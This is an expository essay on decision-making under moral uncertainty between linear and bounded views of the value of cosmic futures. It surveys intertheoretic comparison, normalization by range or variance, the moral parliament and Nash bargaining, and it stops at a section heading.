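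Low credence in amplified versions of a view may not make them harmless. If someone has 0.1% credence in an amplification with a million times as much at stake, it contributes a thousand times as much to her average as the ordinary version would at full credence. If each doubling of the stakes only halves her credence and there is no largest amplification, the average is infinite, as in the St Petersburg gamble. To keep the average finite, her credence must fall faster than the stakes rise, and she can learn little about how fast from her intuitions about ordinary cases.

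Changing one's beliefs as little as possible also makes the exchange rate between the two views depend on personal history. Someone who has always held the linear view and begins to suspect that value has a ceiling would probably keep valuing small goods as she did before. Someone who has always regarded utopia as nearly the best thing possible might keep that judgment when she begins to take the linear view seriously. The two people could end up with the same credences in the two views but very different exchange rates. MacAskill and colleagues also accept that their account of comparisons holds only if absolutism about choiceworthiness is correct. Theories that assume absolutism is false may not be comparable with the rest.

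### Constructing a comparison

Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, proposes that comparisons between theories result from ideal deliberation about what to do given one's moral uncertainty, rather than from an independent scale. This deliberation follows epistemic norms, including one against revising beliefs more than necessary. Riedener argues that this account requires fewer metaphysical assumptions than some rivals.

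A judgment about what to do could determine an exchange rate between the two views. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the linear view and must choose between the common-sense utopia and the 0.001% gamble. Let k be the value of one star system on the linear view, as a fraction of the bounded view's ceiling. The two options are equally good when k is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. If she would choose the utopia after ideal deliberation, k must be lower.

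A comparison based on this one case would be hard to accept in other cases. With k at 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, even a person with 99.9999999999% credence in the linear view would follow the bounded view in choices about a single solar system. In ideal deliberation, she would have to balance her judgments about many cases, and she might have to give up her confidence in the utopia.

MacAskill and colleagues think accounts of this kind get the order of explanation wrong. They describe Kate, who has 20% credence in Peter Singer's view that she must give much of her money to relieve extreme poverty. It seems that she should give, but only because the wrong she would do by keeping the money if Singer is right is so much greater than the cost of giving it if he is wrong. Since this comparison explains why she should give, it can't be explained by the fact that she should. A constructivist has to deny that the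 comparison existed before the deliberation.

### The two-envelopes problem

The result of averaging over possible exchange rates depends on which view's unit stays fixed. This is known as the *two-envelopes problem*, after a puzzle in which one of two envelopes contains twice as much money as the other. Whatever your envelope contains, the other seems equally likely to contain twice or half as much, which averages to 1.25 times as much. It therefore seems wise to swap, but once you have swapped, by the same reasoning, you should swap back.

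Suppose a person has 50% credence in each view and can fund one of two projects. The first is worth one unit on the linear view and nothing on the bounded view, and the second is worth one unit on the bounded view and nothing on the linear view. She thinks a linear unit is equally likely to be worth ten bounded units or a tenth of one. If she measures value in bounded units, a linear unit is worth 5.05 on average, so she should fund the first project. If she uses linear units instead, she should fund the second, because a bounded unit is then worth 5.05 on average.

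The reversal can be far larger with cosmic stakes. Suppose she again chooses between the utopia and the 0.001% chance, with 1% credence in the linear view. Now k could be anything from 10⁻²², where the views agree about the value of the whole reachable universe, to 1, where they agree about the value of the first small good. She spreads her credence about k evenly over the orders of magnitude in between.

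| | Averaging with the bounded ceiling fixed at 1 | Averaging with one star system on the linear view fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia for certain | 0.63 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 0.001% chance of the best feasible future | 2 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The gamble is about 30 trillion times as good in the first column, and the utopia is about 40,000 times as good in the second. In each column, the average comes mostly from the possibilities that give the other view the highest stakes.

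A universal scale would remove the contradiction by specifying the absolute size of each unit, not just the ratio between them. In the example of the two projects, if a bounded unit always has size 1 and a linear unit has size 10 or 0.1, the first project is better. If the linear unit always has size 1, the second is better. If the larger unit always has size 10 and the smaller has size 1, both units average 5.5 and the projects tie. The ratios are the same in all three cases, so someone has to decide how to spread credence over absolute sizes.

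One could set a common scale by fixing the value of whatever we know most directly. We know from experience how good it is when severe pain stops. If both views are theories about how such goods add up, we should fix the value of the small good and let the bounded view's upper limit vary. This favors the linear view, since a small good then has the same value on both views. But someone drawn to the bounded view might feel she knows just as directly that a common-sense utopia would be nearly as good as anything could be, which is a judgment about its share of the maximum possible value.

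### The case for scepticism

Sceptics regard these difficulties as evidence that no common scale exists. A theory's ranking of gambles leaves its unit of value arbitrary, so if a theory consists only of its rankings, no fact can make its unit larger or smaller than another theory's. Edward Gracely holds that comparing value between theories is never possible and recommends acting on the theory one finds most probable. John Broome thinks it is almost always impossible, even between total and average utilitarianism.

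Tarsney quotes James Hudson's version of the argument. An agent is certain that either pleasure or self-realization is the only intrinsic good, but doesn't know which. She must choose between an act that yields slightly more pleasure and one that yields much more self-realization. Because she is certain that one of the two has no intrinsic value, she is also certain that no true exchange rate exists between them.

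*Does MITE Make Right?*, by Hedden, also uses the total and average views as its main example. (MITE, for "maximize intertheoretic expectation", is Hedden's name for a rule like MEC.) In the example, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If one unit of total happiness counts as much as one unit of average happiness, the policy is better under MITE unless the agent is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view, a result Hedden calls crazy. Giving the average view a larger unit only raises the population increase at which the total view determines the choice. Neither theory settles how large that increase should be.

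Economists face a similar problem when they compare one person's well-being with another's. Hedden notes that people at least share a biology. If two patients undergo the same painful procedure, protest equally loudly and have similar brain activity, it is reasonable to think they suffer about equally. It is not obvious that anything could support comparisons between moral theories in the same way.

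MacAskill and colleagues answer that the arbitrary-unit argument would also rule out comparisons that seem obvious. For example, if animals have the same rights as humans, killing them is a far more serious wrong than if they do not. People who avoid meat because eating it might be gravely wrong are weighing how serious the wrong would be. Their reasoning needs more than an ordering of wrongs, which is all a sceptic might take the comparison to describe.

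They also deny that swamping counts against a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. That hypothesis would have dominated any calculation of expected value, yet nobody would conclude that the destruction of the planet must be less bad than it seems. Hedden's case looks different because the stakes on the linear view depend on the exchange rate in dispute, whereas no one doubted that a burning atmosphere would be a catastrophe.

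Tarsney replies to the sceptics that incomparability also arises without moral uncertainty. A person may be unable to weigh her duty to her country against her duty to a sick relative, but we do not conclude that investors should stop calculating expected returns. Similarly, the fact that some moral theories cannot be compared is no reason to ignore moral uncertainty among those that can. Tarsney suggests comparing theories within each comparability class and using some other rule between classes. This answers the general sceptic, but it leaves open whether the linear view and a given bounded view belong to the same class.

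Some comparisons may also be real but imprecise. Riedener (2015), in *Maximising Expected Value Under Axiological Uncertainty*, argues that comparisons are generally possible, though some plausible axiologies may not be precisely comparable. *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons* describes a way to represent imprecision by assigning an option a range of values. The range does not express ignorance of the option's true value, because there is no single true value, just as Chile has no single latitude.

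An exchange rate could be imprecise in the same way. Suppose someone has 1% credence in the linear view. If k covers every rate from 10⁻²² to 1, the utopia is better than the gamble at some rates and worse at others, so neither is better overall. If they could defend a narrower range, with every rate above about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, they should take the gamble and wouldn't have to settle on an exact rate.

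## Equal say by range or by variance

If someone finds no fact that puts the linear and bounded views on a common scale, she still has to choose between futures. She could ask how much influence each view should have over her decisions, instead of how much is at stake on each. The *principle of equal say* holds that theories in which she has the same credence should have the same influence. *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) develops this principle through methods that normalize theories by a statistical feature of the values they assign, such as range or variance, and then apply MEC. Unlike comparisons based on the content of theories, these methods use only those values.

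A rescaling of this kind could have any of three aims: to describe how the theories really compare, to override the true comparison so that theories with enormous stakes do not determine every decision, or to supply a scale where no true comparison exists. The three authors disagree about whether equal say is relevant to the first aim, but they think it is clearly relevant to the other two.

The oldest proposal is Lockhart's rule, which treats the best option in a choice as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli objected that this is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalize the gap between the best option and the average one. The economist Amartya Sen had made a similar point about comparing people's preferences, using a rule that in effect equalizes the gap between the average and the worst. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think the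 choice is not arbitrary and that equalizing variance is the best way to give theories equal say.

### Three futures

Suppose there are three possible futures: extinction, a common-sense utopia in one solar system, and a cosmic future N times larger, where N is enormous. Their values are 0, 1 and N on the linear view, and 0, 0.8 and 1 on the bounded view. A person has 50% credence in each view and weights the three futures equally when calculating each view's variance.

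To equalize the ranges, she divides the linear values by N. The cosmic future is then worth 1 on both views. The utopia is worth 0.8 on the bounded view and practically nothing on the linear view, so its average value is 0.40.

To equalize the variances, she divides each view's values by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, which is about 0.47N on the linear view and 0.43 on the bounded view. The cosmic future is then worth 2.12 on the linear view and 2.31 on the bounded one. The utopia is worth almost nothing on the linear view and 1.85 on the bounded one, so overall it has about 0.42 of the cosmic future's value. N doesn't affect either result, because a larger cosmic future increases the linear view's range and standard deviation in the same proportion.

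The utopia falls just short of being mostly great. It would qualify if her credence in the linear view were below 37.5% under the range rule, or about 40% under the variance rule. Even at 50% credence, she needs only slightly more than the utopia. If bounded value follows the exponential curve and 10²² star systems are within reach, a mostly-great future at that credence requires about 29 well-used systems under the range rule and two under the variance rule. At 60% credence, it requires 17% of everything within reach under the range rule and 14% under the variance rule. The requirement jumps because the bounded part can no longer supply half the total, and only a much larger future can make up the difference.

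### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues argue against equalizing theories by range with the case of Sophie, who has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a bounded utilitarianism, on which value ranges from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer at the door is looking for her family, and a lie would save them. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must tell the truth. She would have to even if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

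Equalizing range can favor the absolutist theory, because range depends only on the two extremes. The absolutist theory sorts nearly all options into two groups, permitted and forbidden, so almost every choice between the groups involves its full range. Ordinary choices involve only a tiny part of the utilitarian theory's range. Variance depends on all the options, and equalizing it shrinks the gap between the absolutist theory's two groups.

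They have a different reason for rejecting the rules that use the average and one extreme. A theory on which a few options are terrible and the rest are about equally good has a mirror image, on which a few options are wonderful and the rest are about equally good. The two theories should presumably have equal influence, but these rules favor one over the other, while range and variance treat them alike.

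Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments. In one, they represent each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it assigns to the options. For the three futures above, with N rescaled to 1, the linear view is close to (0, 0, 1) and the bounded view is at (0, 0.8, 1). A theory that is indifferent between all options has no influence on any decision, and it lies on the line where all the coordinates are equal. A theory's influence can therefore be measured by its distance from that line, which is 0.82 for the linear view and 0.75 for the bounded one. For a given number of options, this distance is proportional to the standard deviation, so scaling theories to equal distances also gives them equal variances.

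The argument assumes straight-line distance. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, the same reasoning leads to the range rule. If distance is the sum of the differences, the reasoning leads to a rule that equalizes the average distance from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance is not obviously the right choice, although it is the only member of this family that treats all directions alike.

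The other argument adapts the idea of *voting power*, the chance that one person's vote decides an election when nothing is known about how others will vote. If a person adds a tiny amount of credence to a theory T, the chance that this reverses her ranking of two options is proportional to the difference in value that T assigns them. If theories should have equal chances of changing the decision, the rule must make the average difference between pairs of options the same for every theory.

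But by T's standard, it also matters how much better the new choice is. Multiplying the chance of a reversal by the size of the improvement gives the square of the difference, and averaging those squares over all pairs gives twice the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this second version more natural. They tentatively favor variance because it is the only rule that both arguments can support. The proof needs strong assumptions, including that the availability of one option is independent of which others are available.

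Stuart Armstrong, who worked with them on the early research, disagrees in a LessWrong post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, where he finds that range, the crudest method, has the best formal properties. Suppose you will receive a proposal in black or blue ink, with equal probability, and the color doesn't matter on any theory. A policy says what to do for each color. If both instructions are picked at random, good and bad ones partly cancel out, so the variance of a policy's expected value is half what it would be if you ignored the color. Under variance normalization, a theory concerned only with this decision would gain 41% more weight from this irrelevant detail, while under range normalization its weight would stay the same.

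A commenter on the post objects that range lets extremely remote possibilities control behavior. Armstrong replies that the rule compares the expected results of policies, not the best and worst things that could conceivably happen. This only partly answers the objection, because the worst policy may still be one that nobody would ever consider.

### One choice at a time or all together

A *narrow* rule, such as Lockhart's, rescales theories separately for each choice, using only the options available. A *broad* rule fixes one scale for every choice a person might face.

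When there are only two options, all narrow rules pick the same one. Every theory that ranks one above the other gets the same gap between them, so the rules pick the option favored by theories with more total credence. Given a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a 0.001% chance of a flourishing universe, someone following these rules would take the gamble with 51% credence in the linear view but keep the utopia with 49%. The size of the universe and the odds of the gamble would make no difference.

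With three theories, this can lead to cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the following example:

| Option | Theory R (40% credence) | Theory S (30%) | Theory T (30%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Theories with 70% of the credence favor B over A, 70% favors C over B, and 60% favors A over C. When only two options are available, every narrow statistical rule therefore recommends B over A, C over B, and A over C.

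Two theories cannot produce this cycle, because the more probable one determines every two-way choice, but adding a third option can still give strange results. Suppose someone has 55% credence in the bounded view and can have either the utopia for certain or a 50% chance of the cosmic future, with extinction otherwise. The bounded view favors the utopia, by 0.8 to 0.5, so she chooses it. If certain extinction, which neither view favors, becomes a third option, the bounded view's range grows to 0.8, and the gap between the utopia and the gamble is 0.375 of that range. On the linear view, the gap is still practically the whole range. Since 0.55 × 0.375 is less than 0.45, she switches to the gamble. Equalizing variance within the choice causes the same switch.

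Tarsney reports that Sepielli found Lockhart's rule can lead to a course of action that every theory ranks below an alternative. The weight-resetting procedures that Gustafsson criticizes can do the same.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer the broad version, partly because of the cycles and partly because it lets a decision matter more on one theory than on another. Whether to lie, for example, may be a minor question for a utilitarian but a grave one for a Kantian. They concede that broad rules are hard to use, since nobody knows where an option falls among all possible options. But they regard their rule as a standard of correct choice rather than a practical guide.

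*Moral Uncertainty*, which shares two authors with the article, tentatively takes the other side. MacAskill and colleagues like that people can apply a narrow rule, at least roughly. They also argue that shifting comparisons are harmless if the theories are incomparable, because using the rule then involves no claim about how the theories really compare. They admit that preferring a broad rule would be reasonable. To say how much of the best feasible future a mostly-great future must achieve, we need a scale that stays fixed when the options change, so the rest of this section uses broad rules.

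### How much weight the cosmic future gets

A broad rule needs a *measure*, a set of weights, adding up to 1, for all possible options. Without one, the variance depends on how finely we divide the options. MacAskill and colleagues give an example in which two theories each have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two equivalent versions raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the theories need rescaling even though nothing important has changed. With a measure, the two versions share the weight of the original, and the variances stay the same.

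The measure solves that problem, but it also has a large effect on the comparison between linear and bounded views. In the three-outcome example, let the cosmic future have weight q, and divide the rest equally between extinction and the utopia. The linear view's standard deviation is then approximately N√(q(1 − q)), so moving from extinction to the cosmic future is a gain of

1/√(q(1 − q))

standard deviations. If q is one in a million, the gain is about 1,000. On the bounded view it is only 2.5. At even credence the utopia's value falls from 0.42 of the cosmic future's to 0.002, and the linear view supplies most of the cosmic future's value whenever credence in it is above about 0.25%.

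Other rules give different results. The table shows the utopia's value as a share of the cosmic future's, assuming equal credence in the two views and N far above a million.

| What the rule equalizes | Equal weights | Cosmic future has a weight of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best minus average | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average minus worst | 0.29 | 0.000002 |
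| Average distance from the median | 0.40 | 0.000002 |
| Average difference between pairs | 0.40 | 0.000004 |
| Variance | 0.42 | 0.002 |

Range is unaffected because it ignores weights. This caused trouble in Sophie's case, where it gave rare extremes as much importance as everyday options, but here it stops a rare outcome from gaining value just because it is rare.

The effect on decisions is considerable, but it falls short of the most extreme swamping. At even credence and equal weights, the person in the example would give up the utopia only if the chance of the cosmic future were above about 42%. If q is one in a million, a 0.2% chance is enough. She would accept the 0.001% gamble only if q were below about one in 40 billion.

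Neither of these measures is especially natural. A more realistic one might put half the weight on extinction and spread the other half evenly over the orders of magnitude from one star system to 10²². If we then normalize by variance, with even credence in the two views, the utopia is worth about 10% of the best future. A mostly-great future requires about 43% of what is within reach, compared with two star systems when three outcomes had equal weight.

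Adding very bad futures also changes the balance. Moorhouse and MacAskill favor equalizing variance rather than range, and say that this makes the gap between extinction and the best feasible future larger on the linear view than on either of their two bounded views. In the example with three equally weighted outcomes, the linear view's gap is slightly smaller. But if we add the worst feasible future, using their illustrative values, and weight all four outcomes equally, the gap is 1.41 standard deviations on the linear view, 1.27 on the view with a ceiling and a floor, and 0.0002 on the view with only a ceiling. The last gap is so small because possible suffering accounts for nearly all the variance on that view.

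All these calculations treat futures as things someone could simply choose, but the rules apply to options, which usually only change probabilities. This affects the range rule too. Suppose an option can at most change the chance of the utopia by ten percentage points or the chance of the cosmic future by one in a million. If each view's range over options is set to 1, the cosmic future is worth a million on the linear view but only 12.5 on the bounded view. So the range rule prevents swamping only if it equalizes the two views' ranges over whole futures, not over the small changes in probability that people can actually bring about.

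### Infinite variance and infinitely many options

The linear view has no best conceivable future, so, as Tarsney notes, a rule that equalizes the best and worst conceivable options across theories cannot apply to such theories. Equalizing variance can still work, because a quantity with no maximum can have a finite variance if very large values are unlikely enough.

Suppose we list futures in order of size, each twice as large as the one before. The square of the size quadruples at each step, so the variance is finite only if each future has less than a quarter of the weight of the one before. If each has a third, the average size is finite and the linear view can rank gambles in the usual way, but the variance is infinite. Dividing by an infinite standard deviation would leave the linear view with no influence. A slightly different guess about the weights of huge futures could therefore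 make the linear view irrelevant instead of dominant.

Infinitely many options are less of a problem in themselves. The argument from distance covers only decisions with finitely many options, and so does the proof about voting power, though it allows infinitely many decisions. The rule can still apply to infinitely many options, because their weights can add up to a finite number, as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1/2.

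One could also keep the variance finite by leaving out every future too large to fit in our universe. The scale would then depend on how large the universe is.

### Learning that the universe is larger

Moorhouse and MacAskill's objection from cosmology applies to any range rule based on the best feasible future. Under such a rule, learning that the universe is a billion times larger than we thought would divide the linear view's weight in familiar choices by a billion.

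The variance rule can have the same problem. If a person uses her current beliefs as the measure and had never considered a larger universe, the linear view's standard deviation also grows a billionfold when she learns of it. If she had already given the larger universe a 1% chance, the increase is smaller, about eightfold when the cosmic future is weighted at one third.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend a different measure, the person's *fundamental prior*, which is the set of credences she would start from before having any evidence. Evidence never changes this prior, so it can't change the scale either. This answers the objection that a discovery about distant galaxies should not alter how the views compare on familiar choices.

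However, it doesn't restore the linear view's influence over those choices. If the prior gives the larger universe a 1% chance, the linear view's unit is already about 120 million times smaller than if the prior allowed only the smaller one. The person has in effect made most of the reduction before looking through a telescope. Someone who thinks the size of the universe shouldn't affect the value of a familiar good will find this only a little less strange.

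The escape also comes more from the fixed prior than from variance. A range rule based on a fixed set of possible futures would be just as immune to new evidence, but it would need a largest possible future, and the linear view has none. Variance doesn't need one if the prior declines fast enough. But it is hard to know how much probability to give a universe of each size before having any evidence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that, if no objective standard constrains priors, a person's prior is just a psychological fact about her. Two people could then agree on all the evidence and have the same credences in the linear and bounded views, but weigh the views differently because they began with different priors.

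### Singer and the Dude

Baker objects to equal say itself, whichever statistic it uses. Imagine someone with equal credence in Peter Singer's demanding view of our duties to people in extreme poverty and in Dudeism, a tongue-in-cheek religion based on the hero of *The Big Lebowski*, which advises everyone to take it easy. Equal say gives both outlooks the same influence. Intuitively, though, she should spend much more of her time and money on helping others than on bowling and drinking White Russians, because far more is at stake if Singer is right.

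A broad rule softens this result because it equalizes stakes only over all her decisions together. Suppose one decision about a large inheritance accounts for all the variance on Singer's view, while on Dudeism the same total is spread evenly over a hundred evenings. The inheritance then matters ten times as much on Singer's view as a single evening does on Dudeism. But Dudeism still has as much influence overall as Singer's view, which Baker finds unacceptable.

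The best reply is that equal say is meant for theories that cannot be compared. MacAskill and colleagues accept that a theory with low stakes should count for less when there is a fact about how its stakes compare with another's, and they would then use ordinary MEC. They use equal say only when there is no such fact, and then it makes no sense to say that more is at stake on one theory than on the other. Baker also gives an abstract version of the case, in which one act may be extremely important and another may be something you should do only in a very weak sense. That description already compares the two, so on this reply equal say does not apply to the case.

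The same reply applies to a puzzle about theories that are nearly indifferent between options. Under the variance rule, a theory that ranks all options equally has no influence, but one that favors bowling even slightly gets a full share. This looks absurd if "slightly" means slightly compared with Singer's concerns. But if the strength of preferences cannot be compared across theories, a theory's preferences cannot be weak or strong overall, because its unit is arbitrary.

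The reply is much weaker when someone uses equal say to avoid fanaticism, as MacAskill and colleagues also consider doing. She then rescales a theory even though she believes more is at stake on it. Someone does this if she thinks a happy life is equally valuable on the linear and bounded views but equalizes their variances because she dislikes the implications. If she instead thinks the views have no common scale, she has no belief about their relative stakes to override, but she also can't defend the result as a response to how much is at stake.

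Leicht (2023) tries to combine equal say with sensitivity to stakes by fixing the total choiceworthiness that each theory assigns across the options. A theory can concentrate its total on a few options or spread it thinly, so the gap between best and worst can vary between theories. With extinction set at zero, a fixed total over the three equally weighted futures gives the utopia 0.29 of the cosmic future's value. The linear view gains influence because it assigns almost all of its total to the cosmic future, while the bounded view divides its total between the cosmic future and the utopia. This method rewards concentrated preferences rather than higher stakes, so Dudeism could gain just as much influence by valuing only bowling.

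## Bargaining between the views and the moral parliament

Equal say puts the linear and bounded views on one scale and adds them together. One could instead imagine representatives of each view negotiating, and do whatever they would agree to. People bargain without first working out how one person's satisfaction compares with another's, so this approach might not need a common unit.

### The moral parliament

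Nick Bostrom described a *moral parliament* in a 2009 blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, based on joint work with Toby Ord. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and one should do what the parliament decides. Someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but donate part of her income to research on existential risks. The utilitarian delegates would give up their influence over everything else to secure that donation.

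Under ordinary majority voting, delegates for a theory with 51% of the seats would never have to compromise. Bostrom and Ord therefore imagine that the delegates believe each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Even a large group of delegates then has a reason to make concessions to a small one, because each vote it wins over lowers the chance of an outcome it dislikes. The delegates don't know that the option with the most votes always wins, so the decision never actually depends on luck.

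Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply this procedure to Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her hundred delegates, 40 count only human welfare and favor the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count vertebrates and favor the linguine, 10 count all animals and favor the curry, and 20 represent an absolute ban on pork. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to choose the curry because no delegate strongly objects to it, even though few rank it first.

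A theory cannot gain delegates by treating more decisions as high-stakes, which limits fanaticism. However, separate votes on pairs of options can form a cycle, as can happen with narrow normalization rules. Newberry and Ord think that almost any approach that avoids fanaticism will allow such cycles, unless it is timid. They also concede that the parliament is a family of proposals rather than a single rule, since its decisions depend on how the delegates vote and what is on the agenda.

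### The Nash solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a formula from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. Let L(a) and B(a) be the values of option a on the linear and bounded views, and let p be credence in the linear view. The *disagreement point*, d, is what happens if the negotiators fail to agree. The *asymmetric Nash solution* is the option that maximizes

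[L(a) − L(d)]ᵖ × [B(a) − B(d)]¹⁻ᵖ

among options that neither view ranks below d. Each bracket is one view's gain over the disagreement point, and the exponents give a view more influence the more credence it has.

The formula needs no common unit. Doubling every value on the linear view multiplies each option's product by 2ᵖ, which leaves the ranking unchanged. A constant added to every value cancels out within the bracket. The ranking depends on proportional changes in each view's gain, so at even credence, doubling the gain on one view exactly offsets halving it on the other.

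The disagreement point matters a great deal, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that no obvious fact determines what would happen if moral theories failed to agree. They suggest several candidates:

- The worst available result for each view, even if no single option is worst for both.
- A "random dictator" lottery, in which each view gets its favorite option with a probability equal to one's credence in it.
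- Something fixed independently of the options, such as doing nothing.

### Dividing the reachable universe

Suppose someone is unsure between a linear and a bounded view, and could decide how humanity will use all the resources within its reach. The linear view's delegates want whatever yields the most value per unit of resources. The bounded view's delegates want common-sense utopias, and a ten-billionth of the resources is enough to reach that view's maximum value. If the delegates fail to agree, the outcome (the disagreement point) is extinction.

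Let y be the share that goes to the bounded view's delegates. The linear view's gain is 1 − y. The bounded view's gain rises in proportion to y until y reaches 10⁻¹⁰, then stays at 1. Raising y to that point barely reduces the linear view's gain, and raising it further doesn't help the bounded view. The bounded view's delegates therefore take a ten-billionth, the linear view's delegates take the rest, and the future is close to the best feasible on both views. The result is the same for any credence in the bounded view above one in ten billion.

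If bounded value instead follows the exponential curve, with a saturation scale of a ten-billionth of the resources, it never stops rising. The bounded view's delegates then take about 23 times the saturation scale at even credence, and about 18 times if credence in the bounded view is only 1%. In both cases, the linear view's delegates get all but a few billionths of the resources.

With equal credence in the two views, a weighted average leads to the same division if the views are scaled to assign the same value to the whole reachable universe. But if they are scaled to assign the same value to the first small unit of good, the bounded view's delegates get nothing, because each unit of resources then adds at least as much value on the linear view. With bargaining, the delegates keep their tiny share without anyone having to choose between these scales.

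Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a similar deal between groups of people. One group turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, total utilitarians settle all the other accessible galaxies, and each group gets nearly the best future it could hope for. Two groups with different linear views would usually gain much less from trade, because each would want all the resources for its own purposes. They could gain more only if some use of resources were very good on both views.

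Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, disputes that a view should get a smaller share because its value levels off. He considers a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favors global health and 40% in one that favors future generations. If value on the first theory rises with the square root of the money spent on health, while the second is linear, the Nash solution with a random dictator as the disagreement point gives health only half the money. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should reduce its share. His objection has less force when a view's ceiling is so low that a tiny share satisfies it almost completely.

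### Giving each view its own share

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend a version of bargaining based on property rights. They begin with the example of Jane, who can't decide whether to give her fortune to a deworming program or to local soup kitchens. They say that, intuitively, she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in the theories that recommend each. Some large donors already do something similar. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, has described dividing its funds among several "worldviews".

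Dividing money between causes is rarely the best option under maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC). Suppose Jane has $100 to donate. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as a dollar for soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the reverse is true. If the theories use the same unit, the expected value of her donations is 340 if everything goes to deworming, 308 if she divides the money 60–40, and 260 if everything goes to soup kitchens.

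In Kaczmarek and colleagues' *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources proportional to her credence in that theory. Representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with one another, and the disagreement point is what happens if each spends its share alone. The Nash solution picks the contract, using the version without exponents because credence already determines the shares. Suppose a donor splits her credence equally between total utilitarianism, which favors paying for fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which favors paying for contraception. If her representatives act alone, their spending cancels out. Both theories assign some value to malaria nets, so the representatives agree to spend everything on those.

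Trade can also affect how someone spends her time. Lloyd imagines Kathleen, who is unsure whether to prioritize climate change or global health. The climate representative mainly wants her to do research, and the health representative mainly wants her to donate. The health representative can trade some of Kathleen's working hours to the climate representative for money. Kathleen then spends more of her career on research and gives more to health charities.

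The universe is divided differently if each view starts with property rights in proportion to its credence. At even credence, each side starts with half of everything, which for the bounded view is five billion saturation scales. On the exponential curve, the bounded view's delegates would lose very slightly by giving up any of their half, and the linear view's delegates have nothing to offer in return. The split therefore stays even, and the linear view gets half of its best feasible value, just short of a mostly-great future. At 10% credence, the linear view gets a tenth of its best feasible value.

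If value on the bounded view completely stops rising at a ceiling, that view's delegates don't care what happens to the surplus. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one representative would be equally happy to spend its money on a car or on malaria nets, and they allow either choice. Giving the surplus to the linear view's delegates would then be appropriate but not required.

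The larger deal becomes possible again if the two sides value different resources. Forethought suggests that some groups may care more about our solar system than about distant galaxies. If this is true of the bounded view, its delegates would gladly trade their half of the distant galaxies for the other half of the solar system.

### A choice that cannot be divided

Bargaining is harder when there is nothing to divide. Suppose someone must choose between a guaranteed utopia in the solar system and a gamble with a 0.1% chance of a cosmic future and a 99.9% chance of extinction.

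| Option | Linear view | Bounded view |
|---|---|---|
| Utopia for certain | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.8 |
| 0.1% chance of a cosmic future | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Extinction (disagreement point) | 0 | 0 |

The Nash solution normally allows lotteries over the options. Let λ be the probability of taking the gamble. The linear view's gain is then almost exactly 0.001λ, and the bounded view's is 0.8 − 0.799λ. The product is highest when λ is about 1.001p, so she takes the gamble with a probability almost equal to p, her credence in the linear view, which is about one half if she gives the two views equal credence.

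If she cannot randomize, she chooses the option with the higher product. At even credence, that is the gamble, whose product is 0.001, compared with √(10⁻¹⁰ × 0.8), or about 0.000009, for the utopia. The gamble's product is higher because the gamble is ten million times as good as the utopia on the linear view, while the utopia is only 800 times as good as the gamble on the bounded view. The utopia has the higher product only if her credence in the linear view is below about 29%.

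These results depend on the disagreement point, even though it is not one of her two options.

| Disagreement point | Probability of taking the gamble at even credence, if she can randomize | Credence in the linear view above which she takes the gamble, if she cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 29% |
| The worse of the two options on each view | 50% | No answer, as both products are zero |
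| A future with a value of −1 on both views | 0% | 99.8% |

In the last row, failing to agree would be so bad that, on the linear view, the gamble's gain is only 0.1% larger than the utopia's, rather than ten million times as large. On the bounded view, the utopia's gain is still 80% larger than the gamble's. Someone who wants to use bargaining here has to explain why gains should be measured from extinction rather than from something much worse.

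Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest two ways of handling choices that cannot be divided. In the first, each theory's representative holds a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the person's credence in that theory. Representatives can make contracts before the draw, but here no contract would benefit both sides, since any change in the odds that helps one hurts the other. The chance of taking the gamble therefore equals her credence in the linear view. In the second, the representatives bargain as if there will be a draw, but the person does whatever was most likely to win. She takes the gamble if her credence in the linear view is above 50% and keeps the utopia if it is below.

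The three authors do not choose between these methods. They apply the methods to someone with 10% credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. One finds it plausible to leave the decision to a lottery, and another finds the idea wildly unattractive.

### When bargaining becomes fanatical

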